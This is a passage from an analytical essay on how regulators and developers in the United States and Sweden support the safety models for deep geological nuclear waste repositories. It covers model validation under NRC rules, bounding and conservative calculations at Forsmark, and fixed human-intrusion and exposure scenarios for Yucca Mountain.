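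Regulators replaced full validation with two goals. A model should have an adequate scientific basis and be accurate enough for its intended use. They ruled out speculative models with no plausible theory or evidence behind them. For other models, they let the required confidence depend on how much the safety case relied on the model.

The burden of proof fell on the developer (DOE in the United States and SKB in Sweden), and regulators would not fix weaknesses in the developer's work. Regulators might build their own models to check the developer's results, but those models would need less validation because nobody would use them to demonstrate safety.

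The strategy has six steps, which a developer can go through several times:

1. Decide which barriers to rely on, and how heavily.
2. Set a goal for how much confidence each model needs.
3. Find out how much evidence for the model already exists.
4. Compare that evidence with the goal.
5. If it falls short, either rely less on that model or look for more evidence.
6. Collect the new evidence and compare again.

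Suppose a repository has to reduce a potential dose by a factor of 1,000 to meet the limit. The developer first claims a factor of 100 for the canisters and 50 for the rock.

| Plan | Canisters | Rock | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Smaller claim for the rock, because its model is weak | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Larger claim for the canisters, after more corrosion tests | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

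Reducing the claim for the rock makes the plan fail by a factor of two. The developer could run tracer tests to support a larger claim for the rock, but in this example corrosion tests justify a larger claim for the canisters. The plan then just passes. It also depends much more heavily on the corrosion model, which now needs stronger evidence than before. (Multiplying the two factors assumes that one barrier works equally well whatever happens to the other. Heat or unusual water chemistry could weaken both.)

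NRC and SKI thought a developer could rank the models by importance or sort them into two to five groups. They did not expect anyone to quantify confidence, and they proposed no numerical criteria for passing.

Their advice on experiments was more specific. Researchers should keep calibration data out of validation, design tests to reveal the conditions under which a model fails, and test linked models together as well as separately. A model needs to agree with more than one experiment, but failure in a small experiment is strong evidence against using it on a larger scale. They particularly recommended treating the repository site as its own natural analogue. If a model can reproduce how the site's groundwater and chemistry reached their present state, there is some reason to trust its predictions.

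Finally, the developer would document every step, including why it accepted or rejected each rival concept, so that others could follow the reasoning. NRC and SKI also wanted peer review, but warned that it might carry little weight unless quantitative analysis of experiments or other evidence supported the material under review.

The white paper represented its authors' views and was not binding on anyone. The binding requirements came two years later.

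### Model support becomes law

NRC issued 10 CFR Part 63, its rule for Yucca Mountain, in November 2001. Under Section 63.114, DOE's performance assessment must include data on the site's geology, hydrology and geochemistry, account for uncertainty in the parameters and justify their ranges. It must also consider alternative conceptual models consistent with the data and current scientific understanding, and give a technical basis for its models. *U.S. Regulatory Perspectives on Model Testing*, by Hill, Munson and Ake, lists the accepted forms of support for models as comparisons with detailed models of the underlying processes "and/or empirical observations" from laboratories, the field and natural analogues.

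The requirement to consider alternatives is an improvement. If it had applied in the 1980s, DOE would have had to keep considering fracture flow at Yucca Mountain, though the rule could not have ensured that the concept was given enough weight.

The words "and/or" are a possible weakness because under Part 63 an applicant could try to support a model by comparing it with another model, whereas the methods listed in Part 60 were all ways of observing something. Detailed models can take too long to run hundreds of times, so DOE often used simplified versions, called abstractions. If an abstraction gives nearly the same results as the detailed model, the simplification has lost little. But both models could be wrong about the rock, so at some point the support has to include measurements.

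The period that the rule covers has also changed. An earlier version of NRC's *Requirements for performance assessment* set no time limit on the duties to supply data and account for uncertainty. The current version applies them to the first 10,000 years, and CustomsMobile's *Requirements for performance assessment* shows it still in force in February 2026. Another paragraph of the same section treats methods that are good enough for that period as sufficient for the later one. DOE calculated its highest doses for the later period, so part of the confidence in those figures comes from a legal decision instead of evidence.

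### The review plan and the seepage model

NRC staff wrote the *Yucca Mountain Review Plan* as guidance for applying the rule, and it imposes no requirements of its own. The plan divides the assessment of the repository's performance after closure into 14 model abstractions, on subjects such as corrosion, infiltration and volcanic disruption. For each, reviewers check whether the description is complete and fits with the other models, whether there are enough data, and whether the results reflect uncertainty in both the data and the model. They also check whether objective comparisons support the model's output.

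Reviewers spend the most effort on the abstractions that matter most for isolating the waste. Some members of the public objected that DOE could then influence how closely NRC examined each subject by deciding what was important. In *Yucca Mountain Review Plan, NUREG-1804, Revision 2, Final Report* (2003), a notice answering more than 900 comments, NRC replied that its own staff would choose which areas needed independent analysis. This meets only part of the objection because, according to NRC's draft of the plan, staff would start from DOE's description of the barriers to learn what was important, although they could disagree with it.

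DOE built up support for the seepage part of its license application in stages. Capillary forces should keep most of the water in the rock around a tunnel, but DOE needed to know how much would drip in. *Seepage Calibration Model and Seepage Testing Data* (2004), from DOE's waste office, OCRWM, describes a model that supplied the concept and parameter values for a second model. The second model, described in *Seepage Model for PA Including Drift Collapse*, calculated seepage for many combinations of fracture permeability, capillary strength and percolation flux, and included tunnels whose roofs had partly collapsed. The modelers separately estimated how much the flow concentrates in some places, because an average over the whole mountain would hide the wettest spots.

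In October 2014, NRC staff found "with reasonable expectation" that DOE had demonstrated compliance with section 63.114 (Dillon 2014, *Yucca Mountain Design Meets NRC Regulatory Requirements, SER Volume Three Says*). The finding covered the performance assessment as a whole, including its treatment of seepage. The staff thought DOE had supported its models well enough for a licensing decision, which is a weaker claim than that the predicted seepage is correct.

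The kind of support varied with the subject. Volcanic disruption of a repository, for example, can't be tested by experiment. Hill and his coauthors, who worked at NRC, report that in the staff's 2011 review, support for the natural hazard models relied heavily on detailed process models and on observations of reasonably similar natural systems. They thought this showed that reviewers could apply the model-support requirement effectively. Nobody had developed an equally rigorous framework for the earthquake hazard models used to design nuclear power plants, so NRC required more support for the repository's hazard models than for a reactor's.

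### Checking after construction starts

Under Part 63, DOE must also run a performance confirmation program, which begins while scientists are still studying the site and continues until the repository closes. DOE must collect data that show, where practicable, whether conditions underground are "within the limits assumed in the licensing review". For example, if miners found far more water than DOE assumed in its license application, NRC would know that part of its decision was based on a wrong assumption.

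Several commenters feared that DOE would use the program to put off work that it should finish before getting a license. NRC replied that it could not grant a license until DOE had met the requirements, and that the program would test the assumptions behind the licensing decision.

A confirmation program can expose early failures and mistakes about present conditions in time for operators to remove the waste, but it can test little of what the models predict for later millennia.

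### Did anything change except the label?

Good evidence supports the suspicion that regulators merely renamed validation. NRC and SKI said in a footnote that they used "validation" and "confidence building" interchangeably. The recommended work also hardly changed. The advice in 1989, 1991 and 1999 was to combine laboratory experiments, field tests and natural analogues, and DOE and the regulators also wanted outside review. Part 60 had called for models to be "supported" all along.

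A DOE contractor's internal review provides a more direct test of what the new approach meant in practice. In 2001, the project's quality-assurance process required a response to problems with model validation, so the contractor asked a team of specialists to examine the models behind its assessment for the site recommendation. Hardin (2001), in *Model Validation Status Review*, reports the results for 128 models:

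| Finding | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validation complied with the project's procedure | 17 | 13% |
| Evidence was available, but the documentation did not comply | 77 | 60% |
| Did not comply, and validation would not be easy | 34 | 27% |

Only about one model in eight passed, so the procedure did more than approve existing work under a new name.

The contractor examined the 34 worst cases and concluded that none of them significantly affected the assessment's conclusions. This was reasonable for some of them, since the assessment did not use the output of 16. However, DOE had used six of those 16 to justify leaving out certain features, events or processes, which is not a trivial use.

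Ten of the others were models that the assessment did use and that the project had always meant to validate. They included the corrosion model WAPDEG and the total system model. Some reviewers thought the evidence for these two was too weak, while the project's staff considered it sufficient. The follow-up restated the staff's case. The contractor expected better documentation to make such disagreements rarer, but these reviewers seem to have doubted the evidence rather than misunderstood it.

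Judging a model's importance by its effect on the calculated dose was also somewhat circular. Analysts could change a weak model and see how much the dose changed. For example, they found that minimizing the protection from the metal cladding around the fuel had only a minor effect. But the dose came from the total system model, which was itself one of the 34. If that model left out a path by which water reached the fuel, the cladding might matter much more than the calculation showed.

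These results show that a project could find most of its validation inadequate and still keep its conclusions. The models in the license application were not necessarily as weak, because the results date from seven years earlier and the team had recommended further testing, data collection and model development.

The objection is largely right about the daily work but wrong about what officials claim and what the law requires. An official who says that a model is adequate for a licensing decision claims much less than one who says that it correctly represents the mountain, and opponents can argue with the first claim more easily because it has a stated purpose. DOE also acquired an explicit legal duty to consider rival concepts, though neither this duty nor the narrower claim improves a bad prediction.

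### What would count as failing

A model could fail DOE's 1989 procedure if the outside committee refused to certify it. Failure is harder to define in the 1999 strategy. If the evidence falls short, the developer collects more or relies on something else, then repeats the process. No step ends with the conclusion that the repository is unacceptable. A developer could run out of barriers to rely on, and NRC could then refuse the license, but the white paper does not specify when this should happen.

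Revising a safety case in response to evidence is sensible, but people can always find a reason to dismiss a disappointing result. To prevent this, DOE and NRC could agree before a test on what to measure, which results would contradict the model, and what would happen if those results occurred.

Suppose a license assumes that at most 1 package in 10,000 has a manufacturing defect that makes it leak within 50 years. Inspectors later check 5,000 packages. If the assumption is right, they should find at most 0.5 leaks on average, and the chance of finding three or more is at most about 1.4%. The agreement could therefore define three or more leaks as a failure and require DOE to stop adding waste until it had explained them.

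Finding no leaks would be weaker evidence. An inspection would find none about 61% of the time if the assumption was right, and about 8% of the time if the true rate was five times higher. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence against the higher rate, but not against failures that start later.

A similar agreement is possible for seepage. Modelers could predict how much water will enter a new test tunnel and state the largest error that the safety case can tolerate. If the measured amount exceeded the prediction by more than that, DOE would have to recalculate the dose with more seepage or stop claiming that the rock keeps water out, and adjusting the model to fit the measurement would not be enough.

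### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Section 63.114 remains the American requirement for model support, but it applies only to Yucca Mountain, where licensing is suspended. If DOE moves the project to another state, NRC will need to decide what kind of support to require. It could ask for observations by returning to the wording of Part 60, or it could copy Part 63, which would let an applicant argue that a comparison with a more detailed model was enough.

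Specialists have revived the term "validation" with a narrower meaning. Finsterle and Lanyon (2022), in *Pragmatic Validation of Numerical Models Used for the Assessment of Radioactive Waste Repositories*, propose "pragmatic validation", which means corroborating a model of one site and showing that it is useful for one purpose. This is close to what NRC and SKI meant by confidence building, and it has the same practical difficulty. Modelers have to say in advance how accurate a model must be, which the teams in SKB's 2026 fracture test generally had not done.

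## Bounding calculations and robustness arguments

A regulator can decide that a dose will stay below a limit without knowing what the dose will be. Developers therefore often calculate a result worse than the one they expect and show that even this would be acceptable. Swift's *Safety assessment for deep geological disposal of high-level radioactive waste* lists such conservative calculations alongside probabilistic ones like DOE's as ways to account for uncertainty.

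A best estimate uses the values that the modeler thinks most likely. A conservative assumption replaces one of them with a value that should make the result worse. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British guide, calls this "being on the safe side". A bounding calculation combines enough conservative assumptions that the actual outcome should be no worse than the calculated one. A robustness argument shows that a conclusion holds under many different assumptions, including some that nobody believes.

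The Swedish waste company SKB used a bounding calculation to account for future ice ages. Its repository at Forsmark would hold 6,000 copper canisters with cast-iron inserts, each in a hole in the granite lined with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. An ice sheet overhead would raise the water pressure on the canisters, but nobody can forecast how thick the ice will be. SKB's *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011) therefore adds up the highest pressures. The clay contributes at most 15 megapascals, today's groundwater 4.5, and the thickest ice sheet supported by geological evidence another 30. The total is 49.5, and a canister should collapse only at about 90. The conclusion is also robust, because ice as thick as the thickest in Antarctica today, about 4,500 meters, would bring the total to only about 60.

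This calculation requires only an upper limit on the thickness of the ice, not a climate model or dates. It also depends on the correct figure for the strength of the canisters, and an error in that figure could be serious because the ice would press on all of them at once. An upper bound on the pressure can show that the canisters would withstand it, but cannot show that they would collapse. Even if the total had come to 100 megapascals, the real pressure might be much lower.

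### Solubility limits and uncredited barriers

Water can hold only so much of a given element, which limits how fast the element can leave the waste in solution:

*release per year ≤ solubility × volume of water that passes the waste per year*

If the solubility is 100 milligrams per cubic meter and 10 cubic meters of water pass the waste each year, at most 1 gram a year dissolves and leaves, whether the fuel would otherwise break down in a century or in a million years. Nagra's *Project Opalinus Clay* gives such limits for a Swiss repository in clay and describes them as "maximum expected concentrations". They are only "expected" because chemists calculate them for a particular kind of water, in Nagra's case clay water without oxygen. *Solubility Limits for Bentonite Near Field* (Hummel, Kulik and Miron, 2023) updated the Swiss values.

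In one calculation, SKB assumed that all the fuel dissolved and its metal parts corroded within 100 years. The release of silver-108m did not change, because solubility already controlled it, but early releases of cesium, strontium and iodine rose. Modelers therefore need to know the dissolution rate only for elements whose release is not already controlled by solubility.

Developers can also leave a barrier out of the calculation, which they call taking no credit for it. The fuel at Forsmark sits in zirconium alloy tubes that should last at least 100,000 years, according to the data SKB had. But local corrosion or hydrogen could crack the tubes, so SKB assumed that they would hold back nothing, which meant it did not have to defend a model of them.

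### Removing barriers at Forsmark

SKB concedes that nobody can prove an assessment is complete, so a harmful process may be missing from it. It partly addresses this with calculations that assume barriers are gone, without specifying what destroyed them. Sweden's limit is a yearly risk of one in a million for a representative member of the most exposed group, which corresponds to a dose of about 0.014 mSv. SKB puts typical background radiation at 1 mSv a year.

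| What SKB removed at every canister position from the start | Highest yearly dose |
|---|---|
| Containment by the canister (a large hole) | about 0.7 mSv |
| The canister's containment and the clay beside the hole | about 4 mSv |
| Both of these, and the rock's ability to hold back radionuclides | in the range of sieverts (thousands of mSv) |

(SKB's descriptions of the second case vary, and elsewhere put the peak at five to ten times background.)

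In the first result, the dose is below background even though every canister has failed, but it is 50 times the Swedish limit. The calculation supports the claim that complete canister failure would not be a catastrophe, which is weaker than the claim that the repository would comply with the limit.

The result also depends on the barriers that SKB assumed would still work. In all these cases, water barely moves at repository depth, only about one deposition hole in six meets a fracture that carries water, and the tunnels stay sealed. In the three cases in the table, the fuel takes about 10 million years on average to dissolve. When SKB combined holes in all the canisters with fuel that dissolves in 100 years, the dose was still above background after 10,000 years, so the 0.7 mSv result offers little reassurance to anyone who doubts that the fuel dissolves slowly.

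Removing barriers one at a time can make each look unnecessary. The rock's ability to hold back radionuclides seems to contribute little while the canister and clay are intact, but it cuts the dose about a hundredfold when both are gone. Barriers can also fail together. In SKB's corrosion scenario, fast-flowing water washes away the clay, brings more sulfide to corrode the copper canister, and then carries the radionuclides quickly through the rock.

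The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), SKI's successor, hired consultants to repeat these calculations. According to SSM's *Reproduction of SKB's canister failure calculations* (2014), the aim was to better understand all the assumptions, models and parameter values behind them. SSM also asked for more information on how the barriers would perform, and SKB summarized its answers in *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark* (2016).

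### Whether more water is the cautious assumption

A conservative assumption is conservative only if it pushes the final result in the right direction. Water seems an easy case, because it corrodes containers and carries radionuclides away, so a cautious modeler might assume a lot of it. But water also dilutes:

*concentration = amount released per year ÷ volume of water that dilutes it per year*

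If a repository releases 1 gram a year into an aquifer that carries 1,000 cubic meters of water a year, the concentration is 1 milligram per cubic meter. If the aquifer carries 10,000 cubic meters a year, the concentration is 0.1 milligrams per cubic meter, so assuming the larger flow makes the repository look ten times better.

The table below gives the concentration in milligrams per cubic meter for four versions of this example. In the second and third, the solubility is again 100 milligrams per cubic meter and 1% of the aquifer's flow touches the waste. In the third, a well collects everything released and always pumps 10,000 cubic meters a year, drawing clean water from elsewhere if needed. In the fourth, the radionuclide has a half-life of 1,000 years, and the aquifer holds a million cubic meters of water between the repository and the well.

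| | Flow of 100 m³ a year | 1,000 m³ | 10,000 m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release fixed at 1 gram a year | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Release limited by solubility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same release, fixed pumping | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Release fixed at 1 gram a year, with decay | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

More water lowers the concentration in the first version. In the second, it increases release and dilution equally, so the concentration does not change. In the third, it raises the concentration. In the fourth, the radionuclide decays on the way at low flow and the water dilutes it at high flow, so the concentration is highest somewhere in between. An analyst who tried only the two extremes would report 0.09 as the bound and miss a value more than five times higher.

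The dilution assumed for a real repository can be close to a guess. Kattilakoski and Suolanen (2000), in *Groundwater flow analysis and dose rate estimates from releases to wells*, found that a Finnish assessment had used a dilution volume of 100,000 cubic meters of water a year for releases to a well, and a Swedish one 2,630. Neither figure came from a groundwater flow calculation. The same release would give a concentration 38 times higher in the Swedish well. Their own simulations of a coastal site gave 30,000 to 460,000 cubic meters a year, and they recommended about 90,000 as a conservative value. The lowest simulated volume would give a concentration three times higher than the recommended one, so the recommended value is cautious but does not bound the concentration.

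SKB does not count dilution as a safety function at Forsmark, because the repository's design cannot control it and the choice of site can control it only partly. Dose calculations for a well must still include some dilution. SKB has also tested the effect of more water on SFR, its repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. Quadrupling the flow through the rock and vaults roughly doubled the highest yearly dose, from 0.0056 to 0.012 mSv, and increasing the flow tenfold raised it to 0.019 mSv. Assuming more water is therefore conservative for SFR, though the dose rises much less than the flow.

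When it is unclear whether a high or low flow is the cautious assumption, a modeler can use a high flow where water meets the waste and a low flow where it dilutes the release. In the solubility example, the highest release is 10 grams a year and the smallest aquifer flow is 100 cubic meters a year, which gives 100 milligrams per cubic meter. No real aquifer could have both flows at once, but the bound holds at any flow because 100 milligrams per cubic meter is also the solubility limit, and water at the well cannot hold more dissolved material than that if the chemistry stays the same. The bound is a hundred times higher than the second row of the table, and a regulator may find it too high to be useful.

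### Cautious parts and the whole calculation

The same difficulty arises, less obviously than in an aquifer, when releases are converted into doses. To reduce computation, SKB used constant conversion factors suited to releases lasting about 10,000 years. Compared with a model of a landscape that changes over time, these factors were usually conservative, giving doses up to ten times higher. But in the case with no canister, clay or retention in the rock, the landscape model gave higher doses from silver-108m at around 1,000 years and from carbon-14 at around 20,000 years, because both had built up in the landscape and reached people later.

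A wider range of uncertainty can also make a repository look safer, an effect specialists call risk dilution. Suppose a failed canister gives people 1 mSv a year for 1,000 years. If the modeler knows when it will fail, the mean dose peaks at 1 mSv a year. If it is equally likely to fail at any time in 100,000 years, the chance that people are receiving the dose in any particular year is about 1%, and the mean never rises above about 0.01 mSv a year. The calculated peak is 100 times lower only because the modeler knows less about when the canister will fail.

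SKB tested whether averaging hides peak doses by comparing the peak of the average dose curve with the average of the individual peaks. For canisters that corrode, the two were almost equal, at 0.177 and 0.179 microsieverts a year. For canisters broken by earthquakes, they were 0.15 and 0.28, so averaging the curves first lowered the peak by almost half. Both figures are far below the limit of 14 microsieverts, and SKB's conclusion stands. With a smaller margin, the choice of measure could have decided whether the repository passed.

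To establish that an assessment is conservative, a modeler has to vary its conservative assumptions in the complete calculation, at several values and in combination, and see how the dose changes. Counting the assumptions is not enough.

### What conservative choices hide

Even a valid bound can mislead about which risk is largest. SKB found that corrosion and earthquakes contribute about equally to the calculated risk beyond the first 120,000 years, but warned that the two contributions are not directly comparable because each rests on different pessimistic assumptions. If one estimate is ten times too high and the other twice too high, money spent on the risk that appears larger may be going to the smaller one. The US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board also criticized conservatism in DOE's assessment.

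Comparing sites with bounding calculations is even harder. Suppose the true doses at two sites are 0.01 and 0.02 mSv, but geologists know the first site less well and so bound its dose at 0.1 mSv, against 0.05 mSv for the second. Both bounds correctly show that the sites meet a limit of 0.15 mSv, but they make the second site look safer even though its true dose is higher.

*Foundations of site selection procedures for deep geological repositories* (2025), an article from Germany's nuclear waste regulator, argues that a conservative calculation cannot justify rejecting a site as unsafe, since the high calculated dose may come entirely from its cautious assumptions. For rejections, the article proposes "anticonservatism", in which assessors deliberately overestimate safety. A site that fails even then is very probably bad. But Germany wants the site with the best possible safety, which requires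 ranking sites, and neither kind of bias is suitable for that.

The article still defends conservatism for deciding whether a site complies with a standard, and accepts even impossible scenarios for that purpose as long as they make the assessment more pessimistic. This seems right, and it answers much of the complaint about hidden information, because a developer can give the regulator a bound for the licensing decision and use best estimates to choose which barrier to improve. Problems arise when one calculation is used for both purposes, or when it mixes cautious values with likely ones until nobody can say what the total represents.

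Too much caution also costs money. The Safety Case Forum guide describes it as relatively common, and the first symptom it lists is a safety case that is larger, more complex and more expensive than expected.

### Bounds with the wrong concept behind them

The most serious objection is that a bound covers only the behavior its conceptual model allows. The old ceiling of 0.5 millimeters a year on percolation at Yucca Mountain would have failed for this reason, and calling it a bound would have made it sound safer than an ordinary estimate with the same flaw.

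Solubility limits have this weakness too. They apply to dissolved atoms, but water can also carry tiny solid particles called colloids, which the limits don't cover. At Forsmark, intact clay should filter out the colloids, so SKB applied the limits only in cases where the clay was in place. Without the clay, the limit on dissolved uranium, for example, may be just as accurate, but it no longer bounds how much uranium leaves.

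The best reply is to build bounds on as little theory as possible. A repository cannot release more of an element than it contains. SKB did not know what share of the carbon-14 in its fuel could turn into gas, so it assumed that all of it could, and that half would escape in one burst when gas pressure forced the clay open. If this happened in the first 10,000 years, a failed canister would release about 10 billion becquerels. If the clay behaved differently and let all the gas out at once, the burst would only double.

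Copper corrosion has a similar upper bound. However fast the reaction goes, a kilogram of oxygen can turn at most about 8 kilograms of copper into oxide, a layer 0.9 millimeters thick over one square meter. The air trapped at closure contains a limited amount of oxygen, and the clay contains a limited amount of sulfide. SKB estimated that these, together with microbes, would remove less than 1 millimeter of copper in the first 1,000 years, from a shell about 50 millimeters thick. This bound is much stronger than an extrapolated corrosion rate because it does not depend on rates measured in short laboratory tests. It could still fail if corrosion concentrated in a few deep pits, or if copper also reacted with water. Over longer periods, groundwater keeps bringing in sulfide, so the bound again depends on estimates of flow and chemistry.

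The inventory limits the total release but not when it happens. Suppose a repository contains 50 metric tons of technetium-99. Drinking water alone would reach EPA's stricter limit only if nearly two kilograms a year arrived at the well, and a steady release at that rate would empty the repository within roughly 25,000 years. If DOE could show that the technetium would come out more slowly than that and without large bursts, it would not have to forecast when packages fail or which path the water takes. DOE would still need some model of the waste or the rock to show this. The bound also depends on the volume of water EPA chose for diluting the release.

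## Human intrusion and future people as fixed regulatory scenarios

EPA chose the volume of water that dilutes a release from Yucca Mountain rather than measuring or forecasting it, because the amount that people will pump from the aquifer in 10,000 years depends on who lives there and how they live. Nobody knows what those people will eat either, or whether some of them will drill into the repository while looking for water. Regulators have set these assumptions by rule, but DOE still has to defend its models of the rock.

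### Why people differ from rock

In 1992 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to advise EPA on a standard for Yucca Mountain. Its questions included whether long-term oversight could keep people from breaching the repository, and whether scientists could predict the probability of such a breach within 10,000 years. The Academy's 1995 report, *Yucca Mountain Standards*, answered no to both.

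The committee was fairly confident that geological changes would stay within limits that scientists could estimate for about a million years. Faults in the region slip by about 0.001 to 0.02 millimeters a year, and geologists can trace past earthquakes over millions of years.

People change much faster, and no known law governs how they change. A century before the committee wrote, nobody could pump water from as deep as it lies under Yucca Mountain, and most Americans farmed and grew their own food. The committee could not say which minerals people will value in the far future, or whether they will still drill to find them, since remote sensing might replace drilling. Von Winterfeldt's review for the committee, *Preventing Human Intrusion into a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository* (1994), also listed archaeological digs and unconventional mining among the ways people might intrude.

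EPA took a different approach at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where drillers look for oil and gas. In *Improving Operations and Long-Term Safety of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2001), the National Research Council expected drillers to have reasons to return once institutional controls ended, 100 years after closure. Under EPA's criteria, as Kessler and colleagues describe them, DOE surveys the region's drilling over the past century and assumes that the same rate continues for 10,000 years. These calculations have predicted an average of about eight holes into the repository. Someone who used this method at Yucca Mountain in 1895 would have found no deep wells and predicted a future drilling rate of zero.

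Experts could not supply the missing evidence about future societies. Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth (1991), in *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, had four teams of four specialists describe possible societies near the plant over the next 10,000 years, because no experiment, observation or model could resolve the uncertainty. A volcanologist estimating the chance of an eruption can draw on studies of old volcanoes, but these specialists had no observations of societies that far in the future.

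Regulators still have to make assumptions about future people, because they can't calculate a dose without assuming someone receives it. The National Academy of Sciences committee recommended that EPA choose the assumptions in a public rulemaking. If DOE chose them, people would suspect that it had picked whatever gave the answer it wanted. The committee also advised against a long list of scenarios, since EPA and DOE would then have to claim that the list covered every reasonable future.

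### One borehole

NRC's rule for Yucca Mountain, in eCFR's *Postclosure Public Health and Environmental Standards*, requires DOE to analyze one accident in detail. A crew exploring for groundwater, using techniques common in the region today, drills a single hole through a degraded waste package and into the uppermost aquifer. The crew doesn't notice the waste or seal the hole carefully, so natural processes gradually alter the hole. Water enters the package, dissolves radionuclides and carries them down the hole to the water table. The analysis assumes that no solid waste falls in, and it excludes releases caused by unlikely natural events. The resulting dose must stay within the same limits as the dose from an undisturbed repository. EPA's version, in eCFR's *What are the circumstances of the human intrusion?*, starts with the same single hole.

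The hole lets radionuclides bypass a few hundred meters of unsaturated rock. The calculation therefore tests whether the rest of the system, mainly slow release from one package and transport through the aquifer, still protects people.

The intrusion scenario does not count the dose to the drillers or to anyone else exposed to waste brought up by the drill. The Academy's committee argued that these hazards would be much the same at any repository, so calculating them would reveal little about a particular site. That is a good reason to ignore them when comparing sites, but a weaker one when deciding whether a site is safe enough. At the New Mexico plant, where DOE must count releases at the surface during drilling, those releases dominate the estimates of long-term performance. The committee's better argument for leaving out the drillers was that regulators today can do little to protect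 people who unknowingly drill into highly dangerous material.

It also left out deliberate intrusion, describing attempts to protect future societies from their own conscious choices as "presumptuous", although it acknowledged that the energy left in the fuel might make such intrusion likely.

The rule on timing is less fixed than the rest. DOE must find the earliest time at which a package would be so degraded that drillers could go through it without noticing, which requires its corrosion model. If the model overestimates how long packages last, the intrusion comes too late, when more of the waste has decayed. About 97% of the plutonium-239 is left after 1,000 years, but only 6% after 100,000. The dose limit is also looser after 10,000 years. An optimistic corrosion model could therefore make the repository look better both with and without an intruder.

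Kessler and colleagues propose that future rules set the intrusion at either that time or 1,000 years after closure, whichever comes first. This would be a clear improvement, because DOE could no longer postpone the intrusion beyond 1,000 years by predicting more durable packages.

### The person at the well

The "reasonably maximally exposed individual" is EPA's term for the hypothetical resident who drinks 2 liters of well water a day. eCFR's *Who is the reasonably maximally exposed individual?* defines this person as living above the most contaminated groundwater outside a controlled area around the repository. DOE must survey Amargosa Valley residents to find their average diet and way of life.

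NRC added that the person is an adult, and that the radionuclide concentration in the well water is the average over a fixed yearly volume of 3,000 acre-feet. DOE must also assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they were when it applied for its license, but it has to vary the climate, the geology and the movement of water.

The Academy's committee had offered EPA two other ways to choose the person. In the first, which most members preferred, analysts would simulate many possible plumes of contaminated water and many possible patterns of farms, then average the risk to the group most at risk. In the second, they would assume a subsistence farmer who lives above the worst of the contamination and grows all his food with the contaminated water.

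Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, dissented in a statement appended to *Yucca Mountain Standards*. He argued that if the farmer was safe, so was everyone else with an ordinary diet and response to radiation. Britain, Sweden, Finland, Canada and Switzerland already made similar assumptions. The committee, by contrast, had found no repository project that simulated future farms in this way. Pigford feared that the simulations could give much lower doses and would undermine public confidence.

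EPA adopted neither proposal. It explained in the Federal Register (2001) that it had found no subsistence farmers at Yucca Mountain or along the path of the groundwater, and that simulating a group would be more speculative than defining one person. The person EPA defined always lives above the most contaminated part of the plume, as Pigford wanted, but eats what ordinary residents eat. Fixing the location prevents a form of risk dilution in which uncertainty about the plume's path could lower the average risk, because some simulated plumes might miss most of the farms.

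EPA's reason for rejecting the farmer is weaker. Most Americans lived somewhat like him a hundred years before the committee wrote, so the absence of such farmers today is poor evidence about how people will live over the next 10,000 years.

### From a concentration to a dose

To convert a radionuclide concentration in water into a dose, modelers need a reference biosphere, a fixed description of the climate, soil, farming and human habits at the surface. The IAEA's BIOMASS project developed a method for building one in the late 1990s, after teams in the BIOMOVS tests had made very different predictions from the same description.

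Analysts using the BIOMASS method first write down the purpose of the assessment and the rules it must satisfy. They choose a climate, a landscape and a kind of community, then trace how radionuclides could move through them, for example from well water to grass, then to a cow and its milk. Next they identify the groups whose habits would expose them most. They write equations and collect data only after these steps. Specialists working with the IAEA revised the method around 2020 to put more emphasis on repeating the steps as knowledge of a site improves, and on landscapes that change, such as a lake that silts up and becomes farmland.

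For a well, the basic calculation is short:

*yearly dose = concentration in the water × (water drunk + food eaten × uptake factor) × dose per becquerel*

The uptake factor is the number of liters of well water that contain as much of the radionuclide as one kilogram of food grown with that water. In the made-up example below, the water contains 1 becquerel of technetium-99 per liter and the uptake factor is 5. Each person drinks 2 liters of the water a day and eats 500 kilograms of food a year.

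| Food grown with the well water | Becquerels taken in per year | Yearly dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 0.0005 mSv |
| One-tenth | 980 | 0.0006 mSv |
| All | 3,230 | 0.0021 mSv |

The subsistence farmer in the last row receives more than three times the dose of someone who buys most of their food from elsewhere. That difference comes entirely from the choice of diet, so even a perfect model of the mountain would not reduce it.

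### A convention and a prediction

The rule instructs DOE to assume one borehole. An instruction can't turn out to be false, so nobody can validate the scenario by comparing it with events. DOE will have followed the rule correctly whether nobody ever drills into Yucca Mountain or fifty crews do. The National Academy of Sciences committee stated that its borehole was neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic estimate of what people will do.

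A calculation that follows the instruction can still be wrong. "If someone drills this hole, the dose will be 0.001 mSv" depends on how water, metal and rock behave, so all the earlier doubts about such models apply to it. Oreskes and her coauthors objected that a prediction about an open system holds only when other things are equal. EPA and NRC can stipulate some of those things, such as the diet and the number of holes, but not how water moves through the mountain.

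Regulators have sometimes come close to treating a physical quantity as a convention. According to the eCFR, the NRC fixed the range of percolation flux that represents a changed climate after 10,000 years, with a mean of 41 millimeters a year and limits of 10 and 100. Estimates of the present flux are about 5 to 10 millimeters a year, so the test is fairly severe. Fixing this range differs from fixing future people's diet because evidence from past wet periods could show that the range is wrong. Setting a physical quantity by convention simplifies licensing but does not improve knowledge of that quantity.

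The borehole scenario is similar to a crash test in which carmakers drive a car into a barrier at a set speed. The crash test is useful if cars that do well in it also protect people on the road, even though it does not predict anyone's accident. Researchers can check that against accident records. Nobody can check the borehole scenario this way, so people have to judge by argument whether it is relevant to the dangers that matter, severe enough, and fair to the applicant, the opponents and the people it is supposed to protect.

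### Cases that the rules leave out

The main worry about severity is that the rules may not cover the worst case. The assumption of a single borehole is the easiest to examine, because the Academy's committee expected the effects of several holes to add up in most conditions. If one hole gives 0.001 mSv a year, it would take about 150 to reach the stricter limit. A critic can then ask whether 150 holes into waste packages are plausible, without estimating a drilling rate. If one hole gave 0.1 mSv a year, a second would exceed the limit, and the repository would pass only because EPA had assumed a single hole.

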